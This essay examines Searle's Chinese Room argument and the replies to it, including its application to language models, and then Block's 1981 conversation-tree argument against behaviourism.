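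His target was what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, which only uses computers as a tool for studying the mind. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If running some program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
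2. I could run that program, whichever it is, and not understand any Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's conclusion follows from his premises, but it is narrower than many people think. He denied only that something could understand solely because it runs the right program. He said that a machine can obviously think, because people are machines, and that even a digital computer can think, if that means anything one can describe as running a program, because brains fit that description too. On his view, running conditional rules doesn't prevent a thing from understanding, so his argument doesn't support the everyday inference from "it follows rules" to "it can't understand".

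Searle also thought that we talk as if machines understood because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. We say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He wrote that if Schank's computer understood stories only in the sense that the door understands its instructions, the issue wouldn't be worth discussing. He concluded that the computer's understanding was "zero", unlike his own understanding of German, which was partial.

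The door illustrates this verdict but is poor evidence for it, because the door tests only one condition, while SAM worked out events that a story had left unsaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by "understand" Schank meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what happened in a story. SAM did that, so the verdict of zero understanding must refer to understanding in a more demanding sense, and it must rest on the argument about the room.

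John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can have beliefs, and Searle objected that on such a theory minds would be everywhere. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that we should ascribe beliefs only where this is the best way to express what we know about a system. For example, a child can follow why the furnace goes off if told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared the thermostat to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody would need numbers just to count sets that small. McCarthy's reply explains why it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of whether the thermostat really has any.

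### What is in the rule book

Popular versions of the story usually turn the rules into a list of pairs. Braswell, in *Copeland on Searle*, gives an operator named Gabby a manual of if/then statements, one of which pairs the Chinese for "Why do you want to translate this?" with the Chinese for "I have no clue". A manual like this is a lookup table, and the blog post *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* objects to the argument for that reason. It says the room would understand Chinese if it used an internal model of how things in the world relate to each other, a reply it credits to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson.

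Searle's operator can follow more than a table of questions and answers. Searle wrote that he could have "any formal program you like", and he accepted his critics' description of the room as having a ledger of rules, data banks of symbols and plenty of scratch paper. The operator could therefore follow a rule to copy a shape onto a sheet, put the sheet at the bottom of a pile and go back to page 12. Notes and repeated instructions give the room memory and loops, so with enough paper it can run whatever a computer can. The comparison with nested if-statements is accurate only if they include memory and loops, which one long list of questions and answers lacks.

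A simple lookup table would soon fail in ordinary conversation. If a visitor asks "What was my first question?", a table that matches only the latest message has to give every visitor the same answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that a visitor can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite table has a row for every pair. A huge table could still get through a conversation of limited length.

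In his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), McCarthy complained that both sides had kept the discussion far too general, and proposed asking what the rules would have to contain. He first ruled out some forms of cheating. The book must not work like ELIZA, because even McCarthy wouldn't count that as understanding. It also must not translate the questions into English, or the operator could answer them from his own knowledge. The program has to respond as though it knew the facts familiar to an educated Chinese person. McCarthy therefore separated its facts from its procedures, and a successful room would need a great many facts.

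If the book is only a table, the argument still works, since the operator can look up rows without understanding them. It is even easier to believe that nothing in the room understands, because nothing gets worked out when a question arrives. However, the conclusion then covers only tables, and someone who thinks that a program with a detailed model of restaurants would understand can accept it. If the book can hold any program, the conclusion covers all programs, but a man swapping one squiggle for another is no longer a fair picture of what happens. Some of the sheets on his desk might record, in shapes he can't read, that the customer was angry and didn't pay. These records don't change what the operator understands, but they may well affect whether anything else understands.

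### Who would understand

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but he is part of a system that does. That system also includes the rules, the notes and the data banks. The operator is like a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand a story by itself. In Braswell's example, one person can only multiply and another can only add, but together they can work out 5 × 5 + 6.

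Searle answered that the operator could memorise the rules and the data banks, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The operator would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either. He also thought it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with bits of paper. He further objected that digestion can be described as information processing, which would suggest that the stomach understands things too. This objection applies only if being describable as running a program is the same as running one. Critics later denied that it is, when Searle claimed that even a wall runs programs.

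In 2002 the philosopher Jack Copeland identified a gap in the memorising answer, which Braswell sets out as a missing premise. The premises "the operator doesn't understand Chinese" and "the system is part of the operator" don't show that the system doesn't understand Chinese unless we add that if he doesn't understand it, no part of him does. Inferences from a whole to its parts often fail. A man isn't made of enamel, but the surfaces of his teeth are. Copeland's example is that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve one if asked.

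Braswell adds the case of a patient with blindsight, whose damaged visual cortex left him unaware of objects in front of him. When researchers put trash cans and filing cabinets in a hallway, he walked around them but couldn't say why he hadn't gone straight. Braswell says the patient's visual system understood that the obstacles were there. If that counts as the patient understanding it, people can understand things without being aware that they do, and the operator's feeling that he knows no Chinese doesn't prove that he knows none. If it doesn't count, part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't. Searle could reply that steering around a filing cabinet isn't understanding in his sense, which seems a reasonable reply to the example but doesn't supply the missing premise.

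The systems reply gives no positive reason to think the system understands. Searle accused its defenders of simply insisting that it does. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* likewise complains that the reply gives no way to locate or measure the understanding in the system, and that none of the major replies define understanding. Both complaints are fair, but Searle was the one who set out to prove that no program could be enough for understanding. To block that proof, his critics need only show that his argument leaves open the possibility that the system understands.

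### Two minds in one head

McCarthy described the man who memorises the rules as two characters. Mr. Hyde carries out a process in his head, and that process, Dr. Jekyll, conducts a written conversation in Chinese. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but held that Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In his 1990 notes he claimed to refute Searle's argument in one sentence, saying that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that the first is interpreting.

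The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested much the same in 1980, and philosophers have since developed it into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. On this version, the running program creates a mind that does the understanding, and this mind is distinct from both the operator and the whole collection of man and paper, somewhat as a games console running one game can produce two characters with different abilities. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing at once in this way. John Haugeland said that Searle had asked what it would be like to implement another mind, which isn't the same as having it. David Chalmers called the operator a mere "demon" who keeps the causal process going, and said the operator's experiences are quite distinct from any the Chinese speaker has.

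David Cole gave a concrete argument for distinguishing the room's operator, Searle, from any mind that understands Chinese. Schank's program answered only a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a convincing Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would express tastes, memories and opinions that come from the program, and Searle's own would have no influence on them. Cole then imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. If there are minds here at all, there seem to be two, so neither can be identical with the operator.

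In *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel, a recent critic, gives the room two slots to show the separation between the operator and the room. One slot takes Chinese questions, which the operator answers by following the rule book, and the other takes English questions, which he answers himself. After the room has discussed a story about burgers, someone asks him in English whether he knows what the conversation was about, and he says he had only suspected it was some sort of language program. Asked the same question in Chinese, the room answers, "Of course I know." Zinbiel compares the operator to someone trying to review a film after watching it one pixel at a time. He argues that Searle's readers consult the operator about what the room understands, and that the operator is in no position to judge.

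Cole concludes only that if the program produces understanding, that understanding belongs to someone other than the operator. This doesn't prove that there is a second mind. A novelist can also write convincing answers for a character who is a different height, ate a different breakfast and has a different past, and nobody supposes that the character understands the answers. But if Cole is right, the operator's ignorance isn't evidence for Searle's view, because we would expect it whether or not there was a second mind.

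Searle had considered the suggestion that the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The man does know only this much about the Chinese symbols, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle therefore assumes his conclusion here, which is what he accused his opponents of doing.

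Searle's serious allies included the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thought the argument worked against the systems reply and dismissed virtual minds with some scorn as a resort to metaphysics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a version with as many people as there are in India, and found it very implausible that a "disembodied" understanding could accompany someone's work without affecting his own consciousness. Two minds in one head would be strange whatever produced them, but some experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated suggest that it may happen. Harnad and Penrose give reasons to doubt that there is a second mind, but Searle needs to rule it out.

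### Syntax, semantics and recipes

From 1984 Searle also gave a shorter argument, which doesn't mention a room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its three axioms in their 1990 form: programs are formal (syntactic), minds have mental contents (semantics), and syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough for it. It follows from these that programs are not enough for minds.

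The argument depends mostly on the third axiom. Searle usually supported it with the Chinese Room, so anyone who rejects that argument will want another reason to accept the axiom. Formal logic seems to provide one. A logician who invents a symbolic language first lists the symbols and the rules for combining them, and only then says what the symbols stand for. The rules don't determine what they stand for, just as the tests in the hamburger program didn't determine whether it was about hamburgers or parcels.

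A running computer is more than a set of rules on paper. Chalmers made this point in 1996 by parodying Searle's argument. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because "syntactic" describes the written recipe, while crumbliness is a property of the cake. Likewise, a printed program can't add two numbers, but a machine running it goes through physical changes that can have properties the text lacks.

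In Daniel Dennett's summary, Searle believes that if an object lacks the power to cause mental phenomena, you can't give it that power by "reorganizing the conditional dependencies of transitions between its states". That phrase describes well how conditional rules work. If the hamburger program stores "burned", it goes on to test whether the man paid; if it had stored "not burned", it would have tested for a tip. Programming a machine means arranging a vast number of such dependencies, and Dennett thought this was exactly what could give something a mind. But he also thought it unlikely in practice that the right programs could run on anything but organic brains.

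Searle said in his 1980 paper that a formal program has no causal powers except to produce its next stage when it runs, and that everything else depends on what the machine is made of. Similarly, a recipe works because the cook uses flour and butter, and someone who follows it with sand gets no cake. One could run Schank's program on water pipes, or on a computer that Weizenbaum had described, made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle thought that understanding is a biological product like milk, and that simulating its formal pattern won't produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

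The disagreement is about which properties of a brain matter. Searle is right if the material is essential to understanding, as it is to wetness or crumbliness, but the organisation is enough if understanding is like playing chess, since a game played by post on paper is still chess. Several theories of meaning support Dennett's side. According to one family of theories, a state can mean "kiwi" because of its causal connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". According to another, it can do so because of its connections to actual kiwis, as the robot reply proposes. Searle accepted neither, but he allowed that Martians with quite different chemistry might think, and called this an empirical question. He never said which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding, so it is hard to know how to find out whether a computer lacks them.

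### Simulated brains and artificial neurons

The brain simulator reply proposes a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. Searle found this an odd suggestion from people who had said that one needn't know how the brain works to know how the mind works. He imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The rules tell the man which valves to turn, and once the pipes have reproduced all the right firings, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle took it as obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

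The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's appeal changes in the water-pipe version. In the original room he relied on what he himself would fail to understand, but here he relies mostly on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. This is the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, and it would count against brains as much as against pipes. Cole reversed the story by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it incredible that together they produced someone who understood English.

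Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed in 1990 that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed the kind of program in it. They thought that a system organised like a brain, with many simple units working in parallel, might understand. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a small set of instructions, and said that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese. Dneprov's delegates had faced the same question in their stadium, and in both cases an appeal to what seems obvious doesn't settle it.

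The neuron-replacement argument is harder for Searle to dismiss. Zenon Pylyshyn asked in 1980 what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would keep talking as you do now but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". In a later version, a patient named Otto loses one neuron to disease and gets an artificial one that Searle controls by radio from his room. Searle follows a program that makes the artificial neuron behave as the old one did, so the rest of Otto's brain works as before. The disease then spreads until Searle is doing the work of all Otto's neurons.

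Otto's behaviour stays the same throughout, so he will never complain that words have lost their meaning. If his understanding disappears, it does so either at a point that no one, including Otto, can report, or gradually, without affecting what he says. There is little reason to believe either possibility except a prior conviction that programs can't understand. A defender of Searle can still say that the replacements release real chemicals inside a living body, so they copy some of the brain's causal powers as well as its formal pattern. The case also assumes that a program can match every neuron. Even if all of this is accepted, the case supports only the claim that some program could take part in understanding, and gives no reason to think that ELIZA or SAM understands anything.

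### Can readers trust their intuitions?

According to the other minds reply, our only evidence that other people understand is what they say and do, so we should accept the same evidence from a computer. Searle answered briefly that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is sound, because behaviour is evidence of understanding but can mislead.

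Behavior is still evidence of understanding. If visitors from another planet learned our language and discussed our films with us, hardly anyone would insist on examining their tissues before accepting that they understood. Searle himself agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would change our minds on learning that it ran a formal program. Whether we should depends on whether the Chinese Room argument succeeds, so he can't use that reaction to support the argument.

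Other critics doubt that anyone can judge the room by imagining it. Dennett called it an "intuition pump", a story that draws out a reaction without justifying it, and he and Steven Pinker stressed how slowly the operator would work. The Churchlands had compared the room to a dark one in which a man waves a magnet. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, but the man sees no light because he can't wave it nearly fast enough. He would be wrong to conclude that light is something else. Pinker thought Searle had similarly slowed computation to a speed at which people no longer recognise it as understanding.

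Speed matters less to understanding itself. Dennett argued that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice, but Maudlin replied that extreme slowness doesn't prevent a system from thinking. If we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't decide that we had never understood English. The magnet example does show that a slow, simplified version of a process can give a false impression of it. This is a reason for readers to be less confident in their verdict on the room, but not to adopt the opposite one.

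### From understanding to consciousness

In 2010 Searle wrote that he had shown, thirty years before, that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or intentionality. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, when Searle says that other chemistries might produce it, and the argument doesn't rely on it. The writer Robert Wright makes the latter point in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, though he is slightly wrong to say that the paper never mentions consciousness. Searle made the connection almost at once. In his published replies to the paper's first critics, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he already told them to insist on the first-person point of view, and he identified the kind of intentionality he cared about with the conscious kind. He came to hold that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious.

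If understanding involves a conscious grasp of meaning, one part of Searle's argument becomes easier to defend. The operator can reliably report that he lacks such a grasp, and examples of skill without awareness, such as blindsight, no longer count as understanding. He still cannot report what another mind might feel. The conclusion also becomes much harder to test, because no answer a machine gives could show whether it is conscious.

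Some people use "understand" more modestly than Searle does. Dennett said that Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce awareness of meaning. We readily say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first settling what they experience. If understanding means giving good answers in new cases, the room understands Chinese, because Searle stipulated that it gives such answers. Whether its states are about anything depends on which theory of meaning is right. The question of whether the room understands is as difficult as consciousness itself only if understanding has to be conscious.

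### The room and language models

By the time Searle died in 2025, computers could discuss hamburgers at length. Wright thinks language models have refuted Searle's argument. Searle said that computers have syntax but no semantics, and Wright answers that a language model places words in a space according to what they mean. His simplified example rates animals on two scales, deadliness and speed, which puts a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so the two small venomous animals are close together. A real model has thousands of scales, and nobody enters the positions by hand. In a November 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Wright called it amazing that a machine trained only to predict "gibberish symbols" ends up representing what words mean.

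Wright argues that the manuals in Searle's room contain no map of how words relate to one another. But Searle allowed any program, and that includes a language model. An operator could do the model's arithmetic by hand, using weights from a very large book, and after centuries he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". The second premise therefore still holds. But the example weakens Searle's claim that there is nothing in the room except squiggles followed by squoggles, because the numbers in the book would encode how hamburgers relate to restaurants, cows and bread. Wright considers this clearly semantics in some sense, though he leaves open whether it is also intentionality. Searle could object that the map relates words only to one another, but Wright thinks that objection can be met with models that also recognise images.

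Mind Matters (2024) replied to Wright that the basic mechanism of language models isn't new. It summarised Searle as arguing that a machine can seem to understand without understanding "because it operates entirely based upon rules". Many people now remember the argument this way, but this version leaves out Searle's qualification that brains also run programs, and therefore his reason for thinking that something besides rules must explain why brains understand.

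Other sceptics have replaced the room with thought experiments designed for systems that learn. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) recounts one by the linguist Emily Bender, in which a person who knows no Thai is shut in a library of Thai books. The person has no rule book and has to find the patterns alone, which is closer to how a language model trains. According to the argument, the person would never learn from these patterns what the words refer to. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses his own thought experiment to argue that an "ambiguity barrier" stops language models, as currently designed and trained, from connecting words to definite concepts. If he is right, these models don't understand, but a better program still might, so his claim is much narrower than Searle's.

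*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also moves from the room to the question of how words connect to the world. It says that using Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as the model of an unintelligible language shows a strong Western bias. The logic would be the same with any language the operator couldn't read. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the room only to mark the limits of symbol manipulation, and says it isn't arguing against machine intelligence comparable to ours. It warns that if real understanding ever arose in a machine, we might miss it and claim that the machine merely acts as if it knew Chinese. Zinbiel thinks the room is useless for judging language models, but his verdict on the present ones is fairly close to Searle's. He thinks they understand much more than the programs of the last century, but not deeply, partly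 because they haven't learned from moving around in the physical world. He sees no reason why later systems couldn't come to understand deeply.

The defenders closest to Searle's later position now talk mostly about life. In November 2026, CafeF's *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ* reported an argument by the Harvard researcher David Weinberger, who starts from the Chinese Room and adds what he thinks Searle left unexplained. Weinberger says things matter to people because they have living bodies that can be harmed and will die, while a chatbot has nothing like that at stake. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, also considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If they are right, a computer isn't conscious because it isn't alive, rather than because it follows conditional rules, and an unconscious machine might still understand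 a story about a hamburger in one of the less demanding senses.

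## Block's conversation tree, 1981

Searle's argument applies to every program, but an older one applies only to programs whose replies are all stored in advance. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made it in 1956, in the opening pages of *Automata Studies*, a book they edited. They liked that Turing's test deals only with behaviour, but wrote that someone could in principle design a machine with a prepared response to every possible input, where the input includes everything said so far. The machine would pass the test by looking up each answer in a "dictionary", which isn't what we usually mean by thinking. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes them as adding that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

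In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block developed the objection in full. He argued against behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Behaviourists already had trouble with pain, because a perfect actor could show every sign of it and feel nothing. It is harder to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without having it. Block therefore gave the behaviourist the best definition of intelligence he could find, the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The word "capacity" allows for people who are paralysed and clever people who pretend not to be clever. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than someone else. He then described a machine that fits this definition but, in his view, has no intelligence.

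### Building the machine

Suppose the test lasts an hour. Block calls a series of sentences that can be typed in that time a typable string. Because typing speed and the number of keys are limited, the number of typable strings is enormous but finite. Most of them are rubbish. A large and clever team goes through them all and keeps the sensible strings, those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. The first speaker is the judge, who may type anything, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge asks for it.

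The first version of the machine, the string-searcher, has all the sensible strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The second version, the tree-searcher, stores the same kind of material as nested conditionals. For each thing the judge might type first, the programmers write a single reply. Below that reply they list everything the judge might type next, again with one reply to each. Block suggested that they imitate a definite person, such as an aunt whose nephew has brought her to the keyboard to answer silly questions. In a later account, Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, gave two of her replies,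 the ones about her nephew below. With some invented lines around them, the first two levels of the tree look like this:

```
if the judge's 1st message is "Explain general relativity":
    print "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."
    if the 2nd message is "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!":
        print "My nephew warned me that you might type
               some weird messages."
    otherwise, if it is "What did I just ask you?":
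        print "About relativity. I'm not deaf."
    (and so on, for every other 2nd message)
otherwise, if it is "How are you?":
    print "My feet hurt."
    if the 2nd message is "What did I just ask you?":
        print "How I was."
    (and so on, for every other 2nd message)
(and so on, for every other 1st message)
```

Unlike a table that matches only the latest message, the tree lets the machine tell the judge what they asked earlier, because the same question appears on many branches with a different answer on each. The machine needs no separate record of the conversation, since its place in the tree already fixes everything both sides have typed. McDermott points out that a list can do the same job as the tree, and that the machine can look up its next reply in the list using only the judge's messages, because these determine its own earlier replies.

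He also found that Block had left out the timing of replies. If the judge asks the aunt to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203, she should take longer to answer the second question. The judge would recognize a machine that always answered at the same speed, so each reply also needs a stored set of pauses.

Block thought that the method could run a whole robot as well as a conversation. He imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible series in a given time is too. Programmers could in principle list every series and store a movement for each. Nobody would call the Martians stupid just because their eyes worked this way, so an intelligent creature could have a finite range of experiences, and a table could cover them all.

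### The size of the tree

Block based his count of possible conversations on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 such sentences. If each can be any of the 10^15, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings. This overestimates the number of sensible strings, since it includes conversations in which the replies have nothing to do with the questions.

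The tree is smaller than the list because it stores only one machine reply at each point. Of the 100 sentences in a conversation, only the judge's 50 create branches, which gives (10^15)^50, or 10^750, complete conversations. That is fewer than in the list by a factor of 10^750, but still too many to store. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 particles, so if each particle could hold one conversation, the programmers would need 10^670 universes.

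Even this figure assumes that the judge always makes sense. If the judge may type any of the 10^30 grammatical sentences at each of the 50 turns, the total goes back to 10^1500, and judges can also type gibberish such as "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!". McDermott allowed messages of up to 500 characters, with some limits on gibberish, and estimated about 10^367 possible messages at each turn.

### What the machine shows

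Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation and deserves the credit. He compared the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns how Jones does it will stop taking his moves as evidence that he is good at chess.

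The machine also resembles a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because there is an intelligent person at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the judge sat down. The machine itself therefore has the capacity to answer, which makes it, unlike the radio, a counterexample to the behaviourist's definition.

Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so having a sensible answer ready for everything is not sufficient. He called this view psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically whatever anyone said to them, yet only one might be intelligent, because they process information differently.

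Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent being to think as people do. Block thought it would be crude prejudice to deny that Martians we knew well were intelligent just because their minds turned out to work quite differently from ours. He objects to the tree because it works in an unintelligent way, not because its workings are unfamiliar.

Block's conclusion is much narrower than Searle's, because it rules out only one arrangement of rules, in which very simple steps search a huge memory. In a note on Searle's paper, Block said that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, though he didn't defend the claim there. His argument about the tree leaves open whether a program with memory and loops could understand anything.

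According to Block, the tree lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admitted that he couldn't say much more about it. He thought he didn't need to, just as someone can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition. That is fair for refuting behaviourism, but it means his argument gives little help with programs that fall between the tree and a person.

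### Whose intelligence is it?

One objection is that Block's argument assumes every machine owes its intelligence to the people who built it. Block replied that he had made no such assumption. If engineers equip a machine to learn and solve problems, it will produce answers they never thought of, and its intelligence will be its own, just as our intelligence is ours and not our parents'.

Block added in a footnote that the tree would be just as stupid if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers whose intelligence it could echo, because its processing would be just as elementary. His verdict therefore rests on how little the machine does with a question rather than on the echo, and the pun and the chess player only explain why the tree's good answers mislead us.

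McDermott disputes Block's verdict by supposing that scientists may one day write a program that models a person's mind. Automatic rules could then turn that program into the table, with no team of writers. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original. This shows that the table needn't be a record of human intelligence. But the transformation guarantees only the same answers, and Block's point is that different processes can produce the same answers. McDermott's stronger argument is that it is hard to separate trivial mechanisms from non-trivial ones. Programmers often replace a calculation with a stored table to save time, and nobody could say how many such replacements it would take for a program to stop thinking.

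Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argued that the reason is its linguistic behaviour and not, as Block thought, its internal processes. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he explained that we know the machine can only reproduce answers people gave it in advance, and that it would have answered stupidly if they had given it stupid answers. Ben-Yami counts this as a fact about what the machine can do with language. The machine seems intelligent to the judge only because the judge doesn't know this fact, so Ben-Yami thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism.

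This point has some merit, because "answers well in new cases" is an odd description of a machine for which no case is new. But no conversation within the hour would reveal that the machine's replies came from storage. To find out, someone would have to learn how the machine works or change what is in its memory, and both seem closer to examining its processes than its behaviour. Ben-Yami's behaviourism is also unusually broad. It covers anything that people could publicly observe and excludes only what is essentially private, which for him includes unknown physiological processes. If looking at the machine's tape counts as public evidence, he and Block have less to disagree about.

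### The time limit and the size of the universe

The programmers have to know how long the test will last, because the tree would have no more replies if a judge kept going past the hour. Block answered that people can't continue indefinitely either, since few could get through a test lasting ninety years and nobody could get through one lasting five hundred.

A critic can answer that people stop for reasons unrelated to how they handle language, such as boredom or death, and could continue if they had unlimited memory and patience. The tree would still stop at its last branch. Block agreed, but said that describing this difference requires separating the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist isn't allowed to look inside the mind. This is a good answer to a behaviourist, but for everyone else the critic has found a real difference between the tree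 and other programs of rules. The six-rule adding machine, for example, can add longer numbers with the same rules if it has more tape.

The most common objection to the tree is that it couldn't exist. Block's main reply was that it doesn't need to, because the behaviourist is defining the word "intelligence", and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A definition of "bachelor", for example, has to exclude married men in every universe one can describe. In 1981 Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible, if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere and creatures the size of electrons agreed to do the recording. In his later account he dropped this suggestion and said that the machine was only logically possible.

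Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, objects that Turing proposed his test as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. The test therefore needed to work only in the actual world, where Block's tree could not be stored or searched. Copeland suggests that Turing would have answered Block much as he answered the mathematician Max Newman in a 1952 radio discussion. Newman had said that a program to analyse every variation in chess would take only an hour or two to write, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years for it to finish. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this question of time.

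Copeland's reading is compatible with both Block's conclusion and the use of the test as practical evidence. Nothing in our universe could pass by pure lookup, so a machine that does pass must be doing something else. Later writers have built on this point with arguments from size and efficiency.

Block also suggested shrinking the tree by limiting the judge to the 850 words of Basic English and having the machine imitate someone who is bored and rambles, with a few tricks borrowed from ELIZA. McDermott thinks this would turn the tree into a different kind of program. Suppose the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and says that a question about it will follow. The pure tree needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name in a register needs only one branch, but it then has a memory and is no longer a tree in which somebody foresaw every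 reply. With enough tricks like this, the programmers would be doing ordinary AI research, and Block's verdict on the original tree wouldn't automatically apply to the result.

### "What if you turned out to be one?"

Block also considered what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure, but he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads. However, he compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist would have to agree that God would exist in that case, but could do so without giving up atheism.

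Block thought the evidence that people don't work like the tree was overwhelming. If they did, someone would have had to foresee both his argument and a reader's objection to it, and put them both in the reader's brain long ago. He thought that psychology experiments, though crude, were also evidence against it. This reply works well against the tree, but it would not work against the idea that people run on some other set of conditional rules, such as Newell and Simon's, and Block didn't claim that it would. He thought our minds were probably more mechanical than many people like to believe.

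### A machine that computes your particles

Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an "exponential explosion of search", in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that this idea saves the behaviourist's definition. Intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion, and the tree would not meet this definition because it grows exponentially with each turn of the conversation.

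Block answered that requiring a machine to avert combinatorial explosion concedes his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also thought it was the wrong condition. If "avert" means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may turn out to be unintelligent, since our brains may only delay it long enough for us to get by. If it means delaying the explosion, some variant of his machine might do that too.

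He then described a machine that meets the condition. It starts with the position, speed and charge of every particle in your body, and calculates how they all move when light from the screen reaches your eyes. Block assumed Newton's physics to keep things simple. In outline, the program is short:

```
repeat for each instant:
    for each particle:
        work out the forces on it
        update its speed and position
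    if a simulated finger presses a key:
        print that letter
```

The machine solves the same equations again and again, so it needs no more apparatus to run for ten years than for an hour. It would type whatever you would have typed. Block nevertheless judged that where you would be doing philosophy, the machine is only computing the paths of particles to mimic you. He said the same of two versions that are more practical, one that simulates your neurons and one that works from a complete theory of your psychology.

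Block's reasons for denying that the tree is intelligent don't apply to a program that calculates the behavior of every particle in a brain. Nobody thought of this program's answers beforehand, and it has to do an immense amount of work to reach each one. Its individual steps are simple, but so are those of any program. Block attributed our low opinion of the string-searcher to its extremely simple processing, and the particle calculation as a whole is not simple in that sense.

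Block knew he needed a different argument, and he gave part of one for the version based on psychology. He imagined a robot double of you with a tiny person in its head who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your mind. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The tiny person receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it without understanding the question or the answer. Block asked why we should then suppose that there is any thinking in the robot when a computer does the same job.

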